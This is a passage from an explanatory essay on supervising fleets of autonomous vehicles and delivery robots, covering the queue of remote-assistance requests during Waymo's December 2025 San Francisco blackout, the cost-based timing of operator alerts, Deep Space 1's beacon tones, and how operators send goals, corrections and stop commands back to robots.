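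According to Rojas's headline, remote staff also steer the robots through every crosswalk, but neither Korean report supports this. Rojas also reports that Serve Robotics, an American company, cut interventions by a third with a new navigation model. If that applies per hour of driving, NT would rise by half, from 10 minutes to 15 in the running example, and fan-out without waiting would rise from 21 to 31. That is a large gain, but like the other figures here, it is for ordinary days.

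### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there rely on remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car while it continues to drive itself. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

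In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble crossing the affected junctions until about 5 p.m. Requests for confirmation then rose far above their usual level, answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

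Waymo's first account of the night, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts had suspected instead that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the assistants. Waymo's account better fits the early hours, when the power was already out but the cars were coping.

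Two months later, on 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously. Any model of the queue must use assumed request rates, because all seven companies questioned for the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene.

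### How a backlog grows, and what stops it

If a request takes 20 seconds to answer, each assistant can clear three a minute, and 70 assistants can clear 210. If 300 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 90 a minute and reaches 900 after ten minutes. A request that arrives then waits 900/210, or 4.3 minutes. After half an hour, the wait would be nearly 13 minutes.

But 900 cars cannot be waiting if only 829 are in the area. A stopped car sends no new requests until it gets an answer and reaches another dark signal, so each car that joins the queue lowers the rate of new requests. Suppose all 829 cars are in the area at once and send all 300 requests a minute, so that each moving car sends one every 2.8 minutes. When about 250 cars have stopped, the other 580 send only 210 requests a minute, which the assistants can handle, so the queue stops growing. Each car then stands still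 for about 1.2 minutes per request, including the 20 seconds of help.

This cap keeps the assistants' queue from growing endlessly by leaving cars stopped in the road. The cap also depends on how long an answer takes. If each request takes a minute instead of 20 seconds, perhaps because the assistant has to make sense of a jammed junction, the queue levels off at about 640 stopped cars and each is stopped for 9 minutes.

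The assumed 300 requests a minute is probably too high for the actual night. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation and had happened in the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended the service, there would have been about 127 requests a minute. Seventy people could keep up with that if each answer took less than 33 seconds. So either the answers took longer, or some cars sent more than one request at the same junction, or fewer people were free to answer, since the assistants on duty worldwide also help cars in other cities.

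A staffing calculation based on averages does not predict such a night. Suppose that each of 3,000 vehicles asks for help once an hour, independently of the others. That makes 50 requests a minute. At 20 seconds each, they keep about 17 of the 70 assistants busy. Chance would typically move the count up or down by about 7, the square root of 50. The count would practically never exceed 210, the most that 70 assistants can handle in a minute, and the company might well conclude that it had too many staff.

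Vehicles ask for help almost independently when one meets a parked van and another a fallen branch. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask at the same time, so treating them as independent is a mistake. A power cut can also disrupt the response. Waymo had started to recall cars at about 3 p.m. because its own depots had lost power.

The vehicles also affect one another. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed in pictures of the night that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculating about the cause before Waymo had explained it, he argues that poor handling of the queue could cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone. For example, if three cars stand in a line and an assistant answers the rearmost first, that car still can't move. By the time the road is clear, the answer may be out of date and the car may have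 to send another request.

### Waymo's remedy and its critics

Waymo now gets an internal alert when requests about dead traffic signals rise suddenly. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross intersections with fewer confirmations. In its first account, Waymo said the confirmation rules dated from early deployment and that it was adjusting them to its present scale. A check that takes one assistant a few seconds is manageable with a small fleet, but it can overwhelm the team when hundreds of cars request it at once.

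In the example with 300 requests a minute, marking the region would only have to prevent 30% of them for 70 assistants to keep up. Without marking the region, keeping up would take 100 assistants who never paused, or 143 at 70% utilisation. The case for fewer checks also depends on how often an assistant would have told a car to wait when it was ready to go. Waymo's accounts of the night don't give that figure, so nobody outside the company can tell how much safety the confirmations were adding.

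Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He argued that the company should have suspended the service as soon as its vehicles had problems.

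City records partly support the case for an earlier suspension. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a Waymo car obstructing firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. The agency counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes that busy staff didn't record many others. It cautions that its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

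Most of the reports, however, came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. Suspending a service ends new trips, but the cars still have to reach a depot or a parking space through the same dark junctions. In the worked example, the queue is close to its maximum within ten minutes, so an alert has to lead to action in less time than that. Waymo took about 55 minutes from the start of the surge to act.

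Missy Cummings, who studied fan-out and the 70% limit, wants the US government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she and Koopman both want extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size. San Francisco likewise asked the regulator to require emergency plans that scale with the fleet. Backup staff would have to be on site already, doing work they could drop, because people called in from home would arrive long after the queue had peaked.

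Those plans would need to cover emergency calls as well as requests from cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo apologised at a hearing on 2 March 2026 and attributed the slow hotline to the surge in remote assistance requests. This suggests that the two services shared some staff, so requests from cars delayed emergency calls about the same problem.

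Waymo also told the hearing that it had created a form of triage for operational problems and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, or to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Outsiders can therefore check that the remedies address the right problem, but not whether they are large enough.

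### The same surge with 20 robots

Suppose the traffic lights fail in the delivery town and all 20 robots simultaneously send requests to cross. If the operator takes half a minute to handle each request, the last robot waits 9.5 minutes for its turn and the average wait is 4 minutes 45 seconds. Cutting the fleet to 14, which brought utilisation below 70%, shortens the longest wait only to 6.5 minutes, so no sensible ratio of robots to operators prevents long waits when all the requests arrive together.

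A single instruction for the whole area would help far more. If the operator can mark the town centre as having no working lights and tell every robot there to use zebra crossings, one decision replaces most of the 20. The operator can then spend the next few minutes on the robots with no zebra crossing nearby. The console can offer this option when several requests with the same cause arrive within a minute. Designers should work out the longest wait that would result from each event that could affect every robot at once, such as a power cut, snow, a flood, a radio failure or a faulty software update.

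They also have to decide where a robot waits. Smith distinguishes between vehicles that keep moving safely or reach a safe stop while waiting for help and vehicles that pause in a lane of traffic. If a delivery robot asks its question from beside a wall, a 9.5-minute wait only makes it late. If it asks after rolling off the kerb, even the smaller fleet's average wait of 36 seconds is too long.

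## Choose which messages interrupt, and when

A robot that has stopped beside a wall can usually wait another minute for advice, and the operator may need that minute to get a different robot across a road. The console receives all the robots' messages, so it can interrupt the operator with some, hold others back and leave the rest for the operator to look up. Queue arithmetic doesn't help with this choice because it gives every request equal weight.

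### When an alert is worth its cost

An alert is worth sending if its expected benefit is greater than the cost of the interruption. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, turned this principle into a rule for email alerts, in work they first presented in 1999. In its simplest form, the console should interrupt if

p × L > C

Here p is the chance that the operator must act, L is the loss that acting now would avoid, and C is the loss caused by interrupting the operator now.

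Suppose there is a 2% chance that robot 7 is heading for deep water that would ruin £500 of equipment. An alert in time to stop it is worth 0.02 × £500 = £10. If the operator is only looking over the map, the interruption might cost £5, so the system should send the alert. If the operator is guiding another robot across a road, the interruption might cost £20, so the system should wait. The alert is worth sending immediately if the chance of damage is above 1% in the first case or 4% in the second.

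L covers only the loss from the operator finding out later, so it depends on when they would next check without an alert. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between such checks the inspection interval. If a robot blocking a wheelchair ramp does £2 of harm a minute and the operator will next check it in seven minutes, an alert saves £14. If the next check is two minutes away, the alert saves £4, which is less than the cost of even the cheaper interruption. But the console shouldn't assume that an operator who has just become busy will keep checking as often.

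C is uncertain too, because the console cannot observe attention directly. Horvitz and colleagues estimate the probability of each state of attention from evidence such as the person's calendar, sounds in the office and activity on the computer, and then average the costs. With a 70% chance that the operator is looking over the map and a 30% chance that they are guiding a robot, the average cost is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = £9.50, so the console sends the £10 alert. At 60% and 40%, the cost is £11 and it holds the alert. This small change reverses the decision, but the two choices are almost equally good at that point, so a mistake costs little. Misjudging L can matter far more, for example if the designer counts the damage to the robot but not the injury to a person who trips over it.

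### Messages that can wait and messages that expire

Holding a message gives a busy operator time to become free. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, propose holding it until the operator is free or a time limit runs out, whichever comes first. In the simplest version of their model, interrupting a free operator costs nothing, and a busy operator is equally likely to become free in each second, however long they have been busy. Holding the message a little longer then reduces the expected cost as long as

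f′(t) < λ × c

where f′(t) is the rate at which delay adds to the loss, λ is the rate at which busy operators become free, and c is the cost of interrupting a busy one.

Achloptas and Horvitz logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 office workers. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two. If a fleet operator's busy spells also average 43 seconds and an interruption costs £20, λ × c is about 47p a second, or £28 a minute. A message about a late meal that loses £1 a minute can therefore wait until the operator is free, but a message about a robot stopped on a tram line can't.

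But busy spells vary a lot between people. When two other office workers labelled video of their own work, one worker's busy spells averaged 21 seconds and the other's averaged 202 seconds. At 202 seconds, the £28 a minute falls to about £6. A designer should measure busy spells at the actual console instead of using the office figure.

Some messages become useless after a specific moment. In the earlier example of the flooded underpass, the robot reaches the last usable kerb in 30 seconds and the operator needs 20 seconds to respond, so the console can hold the alert for at most 10 seconds. A busy operator has about a 21% chance of becoming free in that time, so holding the alert cuts the average cost of interruption from £20 to about £16. If there is a 10% chance of losing £500, the alert is worth £50 and the console should interrupt when the 10 seconds are up. If the chance is 2%, the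 alert is worth only £10, so the console should hold it for 10 seconds in case the operator becomes free, but shouldn't interrupt.

Once the kerb is out of reach, the console should delete the alert, because an operator who reads it late may waste time on a command the robot can no longer follow. If the robot could still stop before the water, whether to do so is a new decision with its own deadline, and the console should work out the value of a new alert.

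### Interrupting between tasks

*Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that detects short breaks between pieces of work and holds notifications until the next break. Sixteen students tested it, each spending about two hours writing a program or drawing a diagram and receiving 16 notifications. Compared with immediate delivery, waiting for a break reduced frustration by 20% and reaction time by 25%, with an average delay of about 90 seconds.

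The software brought these benefits even though it missed many breaks. In an earlier test, six people reviewed recordings of their own work and marked the breaks, and the software agreed with them on only 40–43%. It was even worse at telling major breaks from minor ones. For the student experiment, Iqbal and Bailey retrained it to look for breaks of any size, and it then found 52–59% of them. Breaks are easier to detect on a fleet console, because it can register when the operator has closed one robot's request and not yet opened another.

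The benefit also seems to hold outside the laboratory. Tadashi Okoshi and colleagues report that Attelia, software that delivers phone notifications at breaks, cut the cognitive load of 30 people by 33% in a 16-day study. But neither study involved warnings of danger, and a 90-second delay would be far too long for the robot approaching the underpass. Iqbal and Bailey's software lets the sender give a message a time limit, such as 300 seconds, after which the software stops waiting for a break. The fleet console would need the same feature, with limits as short as a few seconds.

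Waiting for a break is one of several ways to coordinate an interruption. McFarlane, in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, distinguishes four. The last two columns of this table are design judgements for the delivery fleet rather than McFarlane's results:

| Method | What the console does | Message it might suit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Presents the message at once | Robot rolling towards traffic | Disrupts a delicate task |
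| Negotiated | Gives a cue and lets the operator choose when to respond | Robot waiting beside a wall | The operator puts it off too long |
| Mediated | Lets other software choose the moment | Robot running late | The software misjudges how busy the operator is |
| Scheduled | Presents messages at fixed times | Charging plan for the next hour | The message expires before the next slot |

McFarlane's dissertation, *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, reports that his 36-participant experiment strongly supported the main hypothesis but gave mixed support for the narrower ones. It concludes that each method has trade-offs. The Army aviators described earlier understood the situation better when they could accept or refuse a handoff, which gives some support for negotiation. A sensible default for the fleet would be a cue that the operator can accept or put off until a deadline,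 after which the console interrupts if the alert still justifies it.

### Sending fewer messages

Reporting by exception reduces the number of messages, which better timing alone does not do. The system keeps its routine status on the display and sends a message only when something departs from the plan. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a model of a delivery drone. The model labels each task as pending, active, succeeded or failed. A separate list of rules specifies which situations require a message. For example, if the engine fails and the drone parks itself, a rule requires it to send its coordinates to a person who can fetch it.

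The labels fix an ambiguity in the programming language that Archibald and colleagues started from, which removed a task from the list whether it had succeeded or failed. They also used model checking, which searches every possible state of a model, to prove that a drone that registers itself as parked will always adopt the task of sending its coordinates. The proof doesn't cover a drone whose software wrongly registers that it is still flying, or a message that the radio fails to transmit, so those cases need a check outside the drone.

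Merging related messages can reduce the number of interruptions further. Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of several messages and subtract the cost of a single, somewhat more complex interruption. If four robots each have a small problem worth £3 to report, no single report justifies an interruption costing £5. Together the reports are worth £12, which would justify a combined interruption costing £8.

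This addition works only if the messages are independent. Suppose five robots report the same closed footbridge, and any one report would prompt the operator to close the bridge for the whole fleet, saving £10. Together the five reports are worth £10, not the £50 that adding them up would give. But if each robot also needs separate advice to get off the bridge, the value of that advice does add up.

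Several reports of one cause can also make it more believable. Suppose the chance of a flood is 2%, and a robot reports a flood 90% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't. If the robots make mistakes independently, the chance of a flood is about 16% after one report, 62% after two and 94% after three. If a software update has made them all mistake wet tarmac for deep water, the third report adds almost nothing.

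A merged alert might read "Footbridge closed: robots 3, 8, 11, 14 and 17 waiting". It should name the robots so the operator can notice that robot 17 is far from the bridge and must have stopped for another reason. The console can save less urgent news for a summary shown when the operator finishes a task, such as "Since 12:10: two robots rerouted, one running 6 minutes late". If one of the reroutes has since failed, the summary should report the failure and leave out the earlier success.

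### Telling health from silence

Reporting by exception makes silence the normal state, so the operator needs some other way to know that the robots are still working. Spacecraft engineers have dealt with an extreme version of this problem. NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test new technologies, including one that let the spacecraft sum up its condition in one of four radio tones. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, list their meanings:

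- **Nominal:** all is well, and there is no need to download engineering data.
- **Interesting:** something unusual but not urgent has happened, so make contact when convenient.
- **Important:** make contact within a certain time, or the spacecraft's condition could worsen or data could be lost.
- **Urgent:** a critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover without help.

The absence of a tone at the scheduled time was a fifth signal. It could mean that the tone system was off, that the antenna was pointing away from Earth or that a fault had prevented transmission. A planned space telescope was to use a simpler scheme, transmitting only if it needed help. Sherwood and colleagues point out that the ground team could then not distinguish a healthy telescope from one too badly damaged to transmit. They add that even a good tone has to be read alongside its history and the time since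 the last one.

The idea is still in use. NASA (2026) reported that the New Horizons probe woke in June from 321 days of hibernation, and that every weekly status signal it sent during that time was "green". When the probe first hibernated, Lakdawalla (2007) explained that green meant all was well and red meant it needed help.

In the delivery fleet, nobody has to read the robots' "all is well" signals, because the control station can raise its lost-contact alert when a robot misses several in a row. The software that checks the whole robot should send these signals. If the radio sent them on its own, they could continue after the route planner had crashed.

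Unacknowledged messages need follow-up too. The Deep Space 1 team wanted every notification acknowledged, whether sent by email for routine events or by pager for significant ones. In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues describe a fully automatic version that would contact team members in turn until one responded. If the fleet operator hasn't acknowledged an urgent alert within, say, 15 seconds, the console could pass it to a colleague.

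### What Deep Space 1's operators missed

The tones themselves worked well. In three tests in April 1999, the spacecraft's software selected a tone and the ground equipment identified it, although the engineer running the equipment didn't know which tone to expect. The software happened to select the same tone each time, but other tests covered all four tones. A few attempts had problems with wind, frequency predictions or scheduling.

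DeCoste and colleagues estimated that during the extended mission, tones could reduce antenna time from 48 hours to 18 every four weeks, and the cost from $29,198 to $10,950. The flight team did not use the tones to run the spacecraft during the main mission, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have coped if they had depended on them.

The summaries were less successful. When a tone indicated that contact was needed, the spacecraft was meant to send a short account of events since the last one, with the most important data first. If a sensor reading went outside its limits, the software saved an "episode" of readings from around that time. But each episode held only ten samples, two minutes apart, so a 30-second fault could fall between them. The engineers had spaced the samples widely to stop repeated episodes from filling the memory. They later planned to save 20 samples,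 six seconds apart, which would show much finer detail but cover only about two minutes.

DeCoste and colleagues report that the flight team did not rely on the summaries to determine the spacecraft's state, partly because the main tools for viewing the data were on a single workstation belonging to the experimenters. The team's engineers also wanted the software to record the highest and lowest reading of every sensor, including those that stayed within limits. A delivery robot's operator similarly needs the detail behind a summary. If robot 7 reports "two unexpected stops", the operator should be able to open the readings from just before each one.

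### Adjusting the detail to the operator

Deep Space 1 sent the same tone whoever was on duty. Some newer systems vary how much they show according to an estimate of the operator's state. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched simulated buildings that might contain gunmen. Before each search, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, with one of three amounts of supporting detail. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds.

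Akash and colleagues built a model in which trust and workload can each be low or high. The system can't observe either, so it estimates trust from whether the person follows the recommendation and workload from how long they take to respond. It then chooses how much detail to show next. The researchers tested three versions of this approach against an aid that never adapted, and concluded that varying the detail can improve how well the person and robot perform together.

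To keep the model manageable, they assume that trust affects only whether people comply and workload affects only how fast they answer. Either assumption can fail. Suppose a participant believes that the robot's "no gunmen" is right 75% of the time. Light armour would then take 3 + 0.25 × 20 = 8 seconds on average, so heavy armour is the better choice. The model would count that choice as low trust, though the participant trusts the robot a fair amount and chose by comparing average times. Similarly, a fleet operator who answers slowly may be overloaded, or may be carefully checking the street for cars.

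Rare states are especially hard to estimate. If an operator is overloaded 10% of the time and the estimate is right 80% of the time, whether or not the operator is overloaded, only 31% of overload warnings will be correct. A console that removed detail at each warning would usually do so when the operator had time to read it.

Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg, in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, suggest a safer design for air traffic control, in which the system adapts the timing of a message to the controller's situation but keeps the level of detail fixed so that the controller knows what to expect. They developed the design using a scripted traffic scenario and report no test results, but it fits the earlier finding that a short deadline is a poor reason to hide an explanation. If the fleet console also adapts detail, it should vary only optional background and never remove a hazard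 or a deadline because it has estimated that the operator is busy.

### False alarms and hidden warnings

The alert-value rule can produce many false alarms. An alert with a 2% chance of being needed is worth sending to an operator who is only looking over the map, but 49 out of 50 such alerts will be unnecessary. Operators will probably start to ignore them, much as users of software agents stop looking at the requests they approve. If the operator acts in time on only 40% of these alerts, each one is worth £4 and no longer justifies a £5 interruption. The rule considers one alert at a time, so the designer has to include in C the harm that each false alarm does to later alerts.

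Even a fairly accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the fault is rare. Suppose each of the 20 robots checks its camera for mud once a minute, and 1% of the checks on a clean lens give a false alarm. That makes 12 false alarms an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour shift. If one lens gets muddy each shift, only about 1% of the alarms are real. Requiring two positive checks in a row would cut the false alarms to about one a shift if the errors were independent, but it would add a minute's delay. In practice, low sun may cause errors for several minutes at a time, so the improvement would be smaller.

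Deep Space 1 raised false alarms for several reasons. Some of the first alarm limits were in different units from the sensor data. Later, temperatures fell below their limits because the spacecraft was moving away from the Sun. Turning the spacecraft to photograph its targets also pushed sensor readings outside their usual range, though its engineers considered this normal. The software sampled the sensors once a second, so it also caught real but brief excursions that had never shown up in the less frequent data sent to Earth.

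Widening the limits would have stopped many of these alarms, but DeCoste and colleagues warn that wide limits can hide real problems. They preferred a different set of limits for each activity, so that the same temperature could be normal during a turn but trigger an alarm during a steady cruise. Engineers were not used to this and generally supplied one set for all activities. In the delivery fleet, a high motor current is normal on a steep hill, but the same current on a flat street may mean that something is caught in the wheel.

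The spacecraft also carried software that learned from past data what limits to expect. In ground tests, it detected a heater that had switched on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, although nobody had programmed it to look for that. In flight, it monitored only ten temperature sensors and raised three alarms, two of them caused by ordinary turns. Continually updating learned limits is risky, because limits that adjust to harmless seasonal drift will also adjust to a motor that is slowly wearing out.

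A filter does less harm if it controls only what interrupts the operator and leaves the full record intact. After each incident, the designer can look for the earliest sign of trouble in the messages the console held back. If robot 7's wheel seized on Friday and the record shows that its motor had run slightly warmer each day since Monday, the console should alert the operator to that trend in future, even when every reading is within its limit.

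## Design what the operator sends back

Even if every report reaches the operator at the right moment, the robots still act on the goals and facts they already have. If the council closes Mill Lane at noon and tells only the operator, all 20 robots will keep planning routes along it until the operator tells them.

### What a system can't find out by itself

Sensors often can't detect a change of goal. Barnes and colleagues describe a software agent that has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule while watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can tell the agent to give more weight to timeliness and then review its new plan, or suggest sending a drone and let the agent work out the consequences. If the agent could only send reports and not receive instructions, it would keep following a plan suited to the old goal.

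Local knowledge can also be invisible to a system's sensors. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop running its driverless cars during the usual school pick-up and drop-off times, citing 19 cases in which the cars had passed stopped school buses. Topka, who directs the Office of Defects Investigation at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to. The cars' cameras can't detect the district's request, so somebody has to turn it into a rule about times and streets and send it to the fleet.

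The operator may also send an instruction without the reason for it. Suppose the operator sends robot 7 down Church Street. If the reason was to avoid a parked van, the robot should return to its usual route once the van leaves, but if it was to have a robot near the bakery for the next order, the robot should stay. Adding the few words "because of the van" lets the robot respond sensibly when the van leaves.

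Finally, a robot's reports can expose a misunderstanding, but the operator has to reply to correct it. If robot 7 has wrongly registered that the operator is dealing with the van, it will keep waiting until the operator replies. Sensors worn by the operator wouldn't help much here, since they might detect tiredness but not the operator's other plans for the van.

### The work of replying

All this takes time, and the operator may have little to spare. Suppose marking Mill Lane as closed takes 15 seconds. If three robots would otherwise have stopped there and each needed 30 seconds of help, the message saves the operator a net 75 seconds. If no robot was going that way, it wastes 15 seconds. The operator therefore shouldn't have to keep the robots informed about everything. Before the operator enters a closure, the console can show how many current routes it would change. The console can also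 take routine closures directly from the council's records.

Very little direct evidence shows that two-way designs improve results. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* argues for them, but says it "remains to be seen" how information from the human would further help the team. Its experimenters planned to add controls to the robotic mule's display to let people change the priority of its constraints, and to test the result later. The argument for two-way designs rests mainly on cases like those above, in which the system plainly lacks something the operator has. These cases are enough to justify a reply channel, but they don't show how much operators should use it.

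Experiments on giving commands offer some indirect support. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Robots* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They generally did better when they could both call up automated behaviours and direct individual robots than when the interface restricted them. However, the study compared ways of giving orders and did not test two-way against one-way communication.

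### Goals, constraints and plays

The automated behaviours in that game were "plays", an idea that Miller and Parasuraman (2007) develop in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*. In a sports team, a captain calls a play by name and the players fill in the details from practice. An operator can likewise call a play and either leave the details to the automation or specify some of them. Miller and Parasuraman note that specifying more takes more effort but makes the automation's behaviour easier to predict.

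A military project called IMPACT managed mixed groups of unmanned vehicles using plays, which are templates for tasks such as reconnoitring a route with some number of aircraft and some number of ground vehicles. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes how the operator could revise the constraints behind a plan and ask the agent for more of its reasons. NASA researchers built a similar negotiation into software that helps someone on the ground choose a diversion airport for an airliner. The operator can change how much each factor counts and see how the recommendations change, so an operator who disagrees doesn't have to accept or reject the whole plan. Shively, Lachter and colleagues (2017), in *Why Human-Autonomy Teaming?*, treat this two-way communication as a basic principle of such designs.

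For the delivery fleet, a play called "avoid area" might have a boundary, an end time and a choice between waiting and going round. The operator draws a line around the footbridge, sets the end time to 15:00 and leaves the other setting unchanged. Before any robot moves, the console should show a preview such as "5 robots go round by Station Road, 1 waits, 2 deliveries late". The preview matters because a play has built-in assumptions. "Everyone return to the depot" is a convenient command in a storm, but it could send half the fleet through the flooded underpass.

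Operators could use free text for commands that plays don't cover, but the system would have to infer what they leave unsaid. The IMPACT researchers considered adding a chat box, but noted that it would need either extensive training for the person or an agent that can reliably understand natural language. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a robot told to put a glass of water down, which should find a table rather than drop the glass or stand it on the floor. Language models have since become much better at this kind of inference, but they can't tell which of two Mill Lanes the operator meant if nothing in the conversation makes it clear.

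### Corrections, permissions and stop commands

Some messages change a plan, while others only change a fact or permit one action. A robot needs to treat them differently, and the difference shows in what it should send back:

| Operator's message | Example | Useful acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver the meal before the parcel | "Meal first, 12:41. Parcel now 13:05, 10 minutes late." |
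| Constraint | Keep off Mill Lane until 15:00 | "Mill Lane (north) closed to all robots until 15:00. Three routes changed." |
| Play | Avoid the footbridge | "Five robots going by Station Road, one waiting." |
| Correction | That is a puddle, not a flood | "Robot 7 treating water at Bridge Street as shallow. Continuing." |
| Permission | Cross now | "One crossing approved until 12:31:20. Robot watches for cars." |
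| Stop | Stop robot 7 | "Stopping", then "Stopped beside the wall, 12:31:04." |

A correction needs limits on which robots use it and for how long. If the operator says the water is a puddle, robot 7 can use that now, but robot 12 shouldn't apply it an hour later after more rain. A permission also needs an expiry time, because the traffic may have changed if "cross now" arrives 20 seconds late.

Several driverless vehicle companies described their rules in letters to a US Senate inquiry in early 2026. Aurora says its trucks act on a person's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional says its cars stop and send a proposed plan, which an assistant can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes around a blocked pick-up area. May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands and its vehicles can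 reject, adjust or delay a suggested route.

Tesla's letter describes operators with more power. They can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock its doors, reboot its systems or change its destination. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph, then drive it at up to 10 mph. These powers help to clear a car from a dangerous spot, but they also let a mistaken message move it. The car should therefore set stricter conditions for accepting more direct commands.

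Sometimes the person has to do more than answer the system's questions. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car had stopped in a traffic lane almost immediately, but deciding when to move it away required a different judgement from deciding to brake.

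A robot should act on a stop command before discussing it. It can choose a safe way to stop, such as finishing the last metre of a crossing, but it shouldn't ask the operator to confirm the command or treat it as a suggestion it may reject. This is because the operator can restart a robot stopped by mistake but may be unable to remedy the results of stopping one too late.

### Repeating the message back

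When an air traffic controller gives a pilot a new height or heading, the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. Controllers don't accept "roger" as proof that the pilot has understood. In *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, Cardosi (1993) examined recordings from US control centres and found communication errors in fewer than 1% of messages. Errors became more common as controllers put more information into one transmission.

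Acknowledgements help even when most commands get through, because an error rate below 1% can still matter. If the delivery operator sends 300 commands a day and the system misinterprets 1% of them, three robots a day will do the wrong thing. If the operator catches 80% of those errors in the acknowledgement, the number falls to 0.6 a day, or three in a five-day week. The 1% and 80% are assumed rates for software, not aviation figures.

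To help the operator catch these errors, the acknowledgement should show how the system interpreted the instruction, preferably by marking the affected street on the map, and report any consequence the operator might not expect. If the console reports that closing a short lane will delay 11 deliveries, the operator has a good reason to look again. "Message received" shows only that the radio link works. Repeating the operator's words isn't much better, because "Keep off Mill Lane" looks correct even if the system has closed another Mill Lane across town.

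Readback can fail because people tend to hear what they expect. Controllers sometimes miss a pilot's wrong readback, and an operator who sees hundreds of correct acknowledgements will stop reading them closely. The fleet console can show routine acknowledgements beside the robot on the map, where they don't interrupt, and reserve confirmation for commands that are hard to undo or affect many robots. It should also distinguish "accepted" from "done", because a robot that has accepted a new route may still be on the old one if it can't find a safe place to turn.

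### When the system should ask

The system can also start the exchange by asking a question. Like an alert, a question has to be worth the interruption, and the operator has to be likely to know the answer. For example, a robot could ask whether a footbridge is open if the operator has the council's notices in view. It shouldn't ask whether the pavement is wide enough if it can measure the width more accurately than the operator can judge it from a camera.

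A useful question includes the choices, the evidence and what the system will do if nobody replies: "Van blocking pavement. Wait, or go by Church Street (5 minutes longer)? Will wait beside the wall if no answer by 12:36." This fallback is essential because the operator may be busy or the link may fail. Aurora requires that a truck can still make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request goes unanswered.

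Waymo says in its letter that its cars request more context even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant answers. This can save waiting time because the car keeps working on the problem, but it also means many questions expire while someone is looking at them. The console needs to withdraw an expired question at once and prevent a late answer from being applied to the next one.

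### Asking by conformal prediction

A fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask below 80%", is a poor rule for a language model, because a model that reports 80% confidence may not be right 80% of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set the threshold from past cases instead. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a list of options containing the right one at a chosen rate.

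First, a language model takes the instruction and a description of the scene, and proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question, and uses the probability the model assigns to each option's letter as that option's score.

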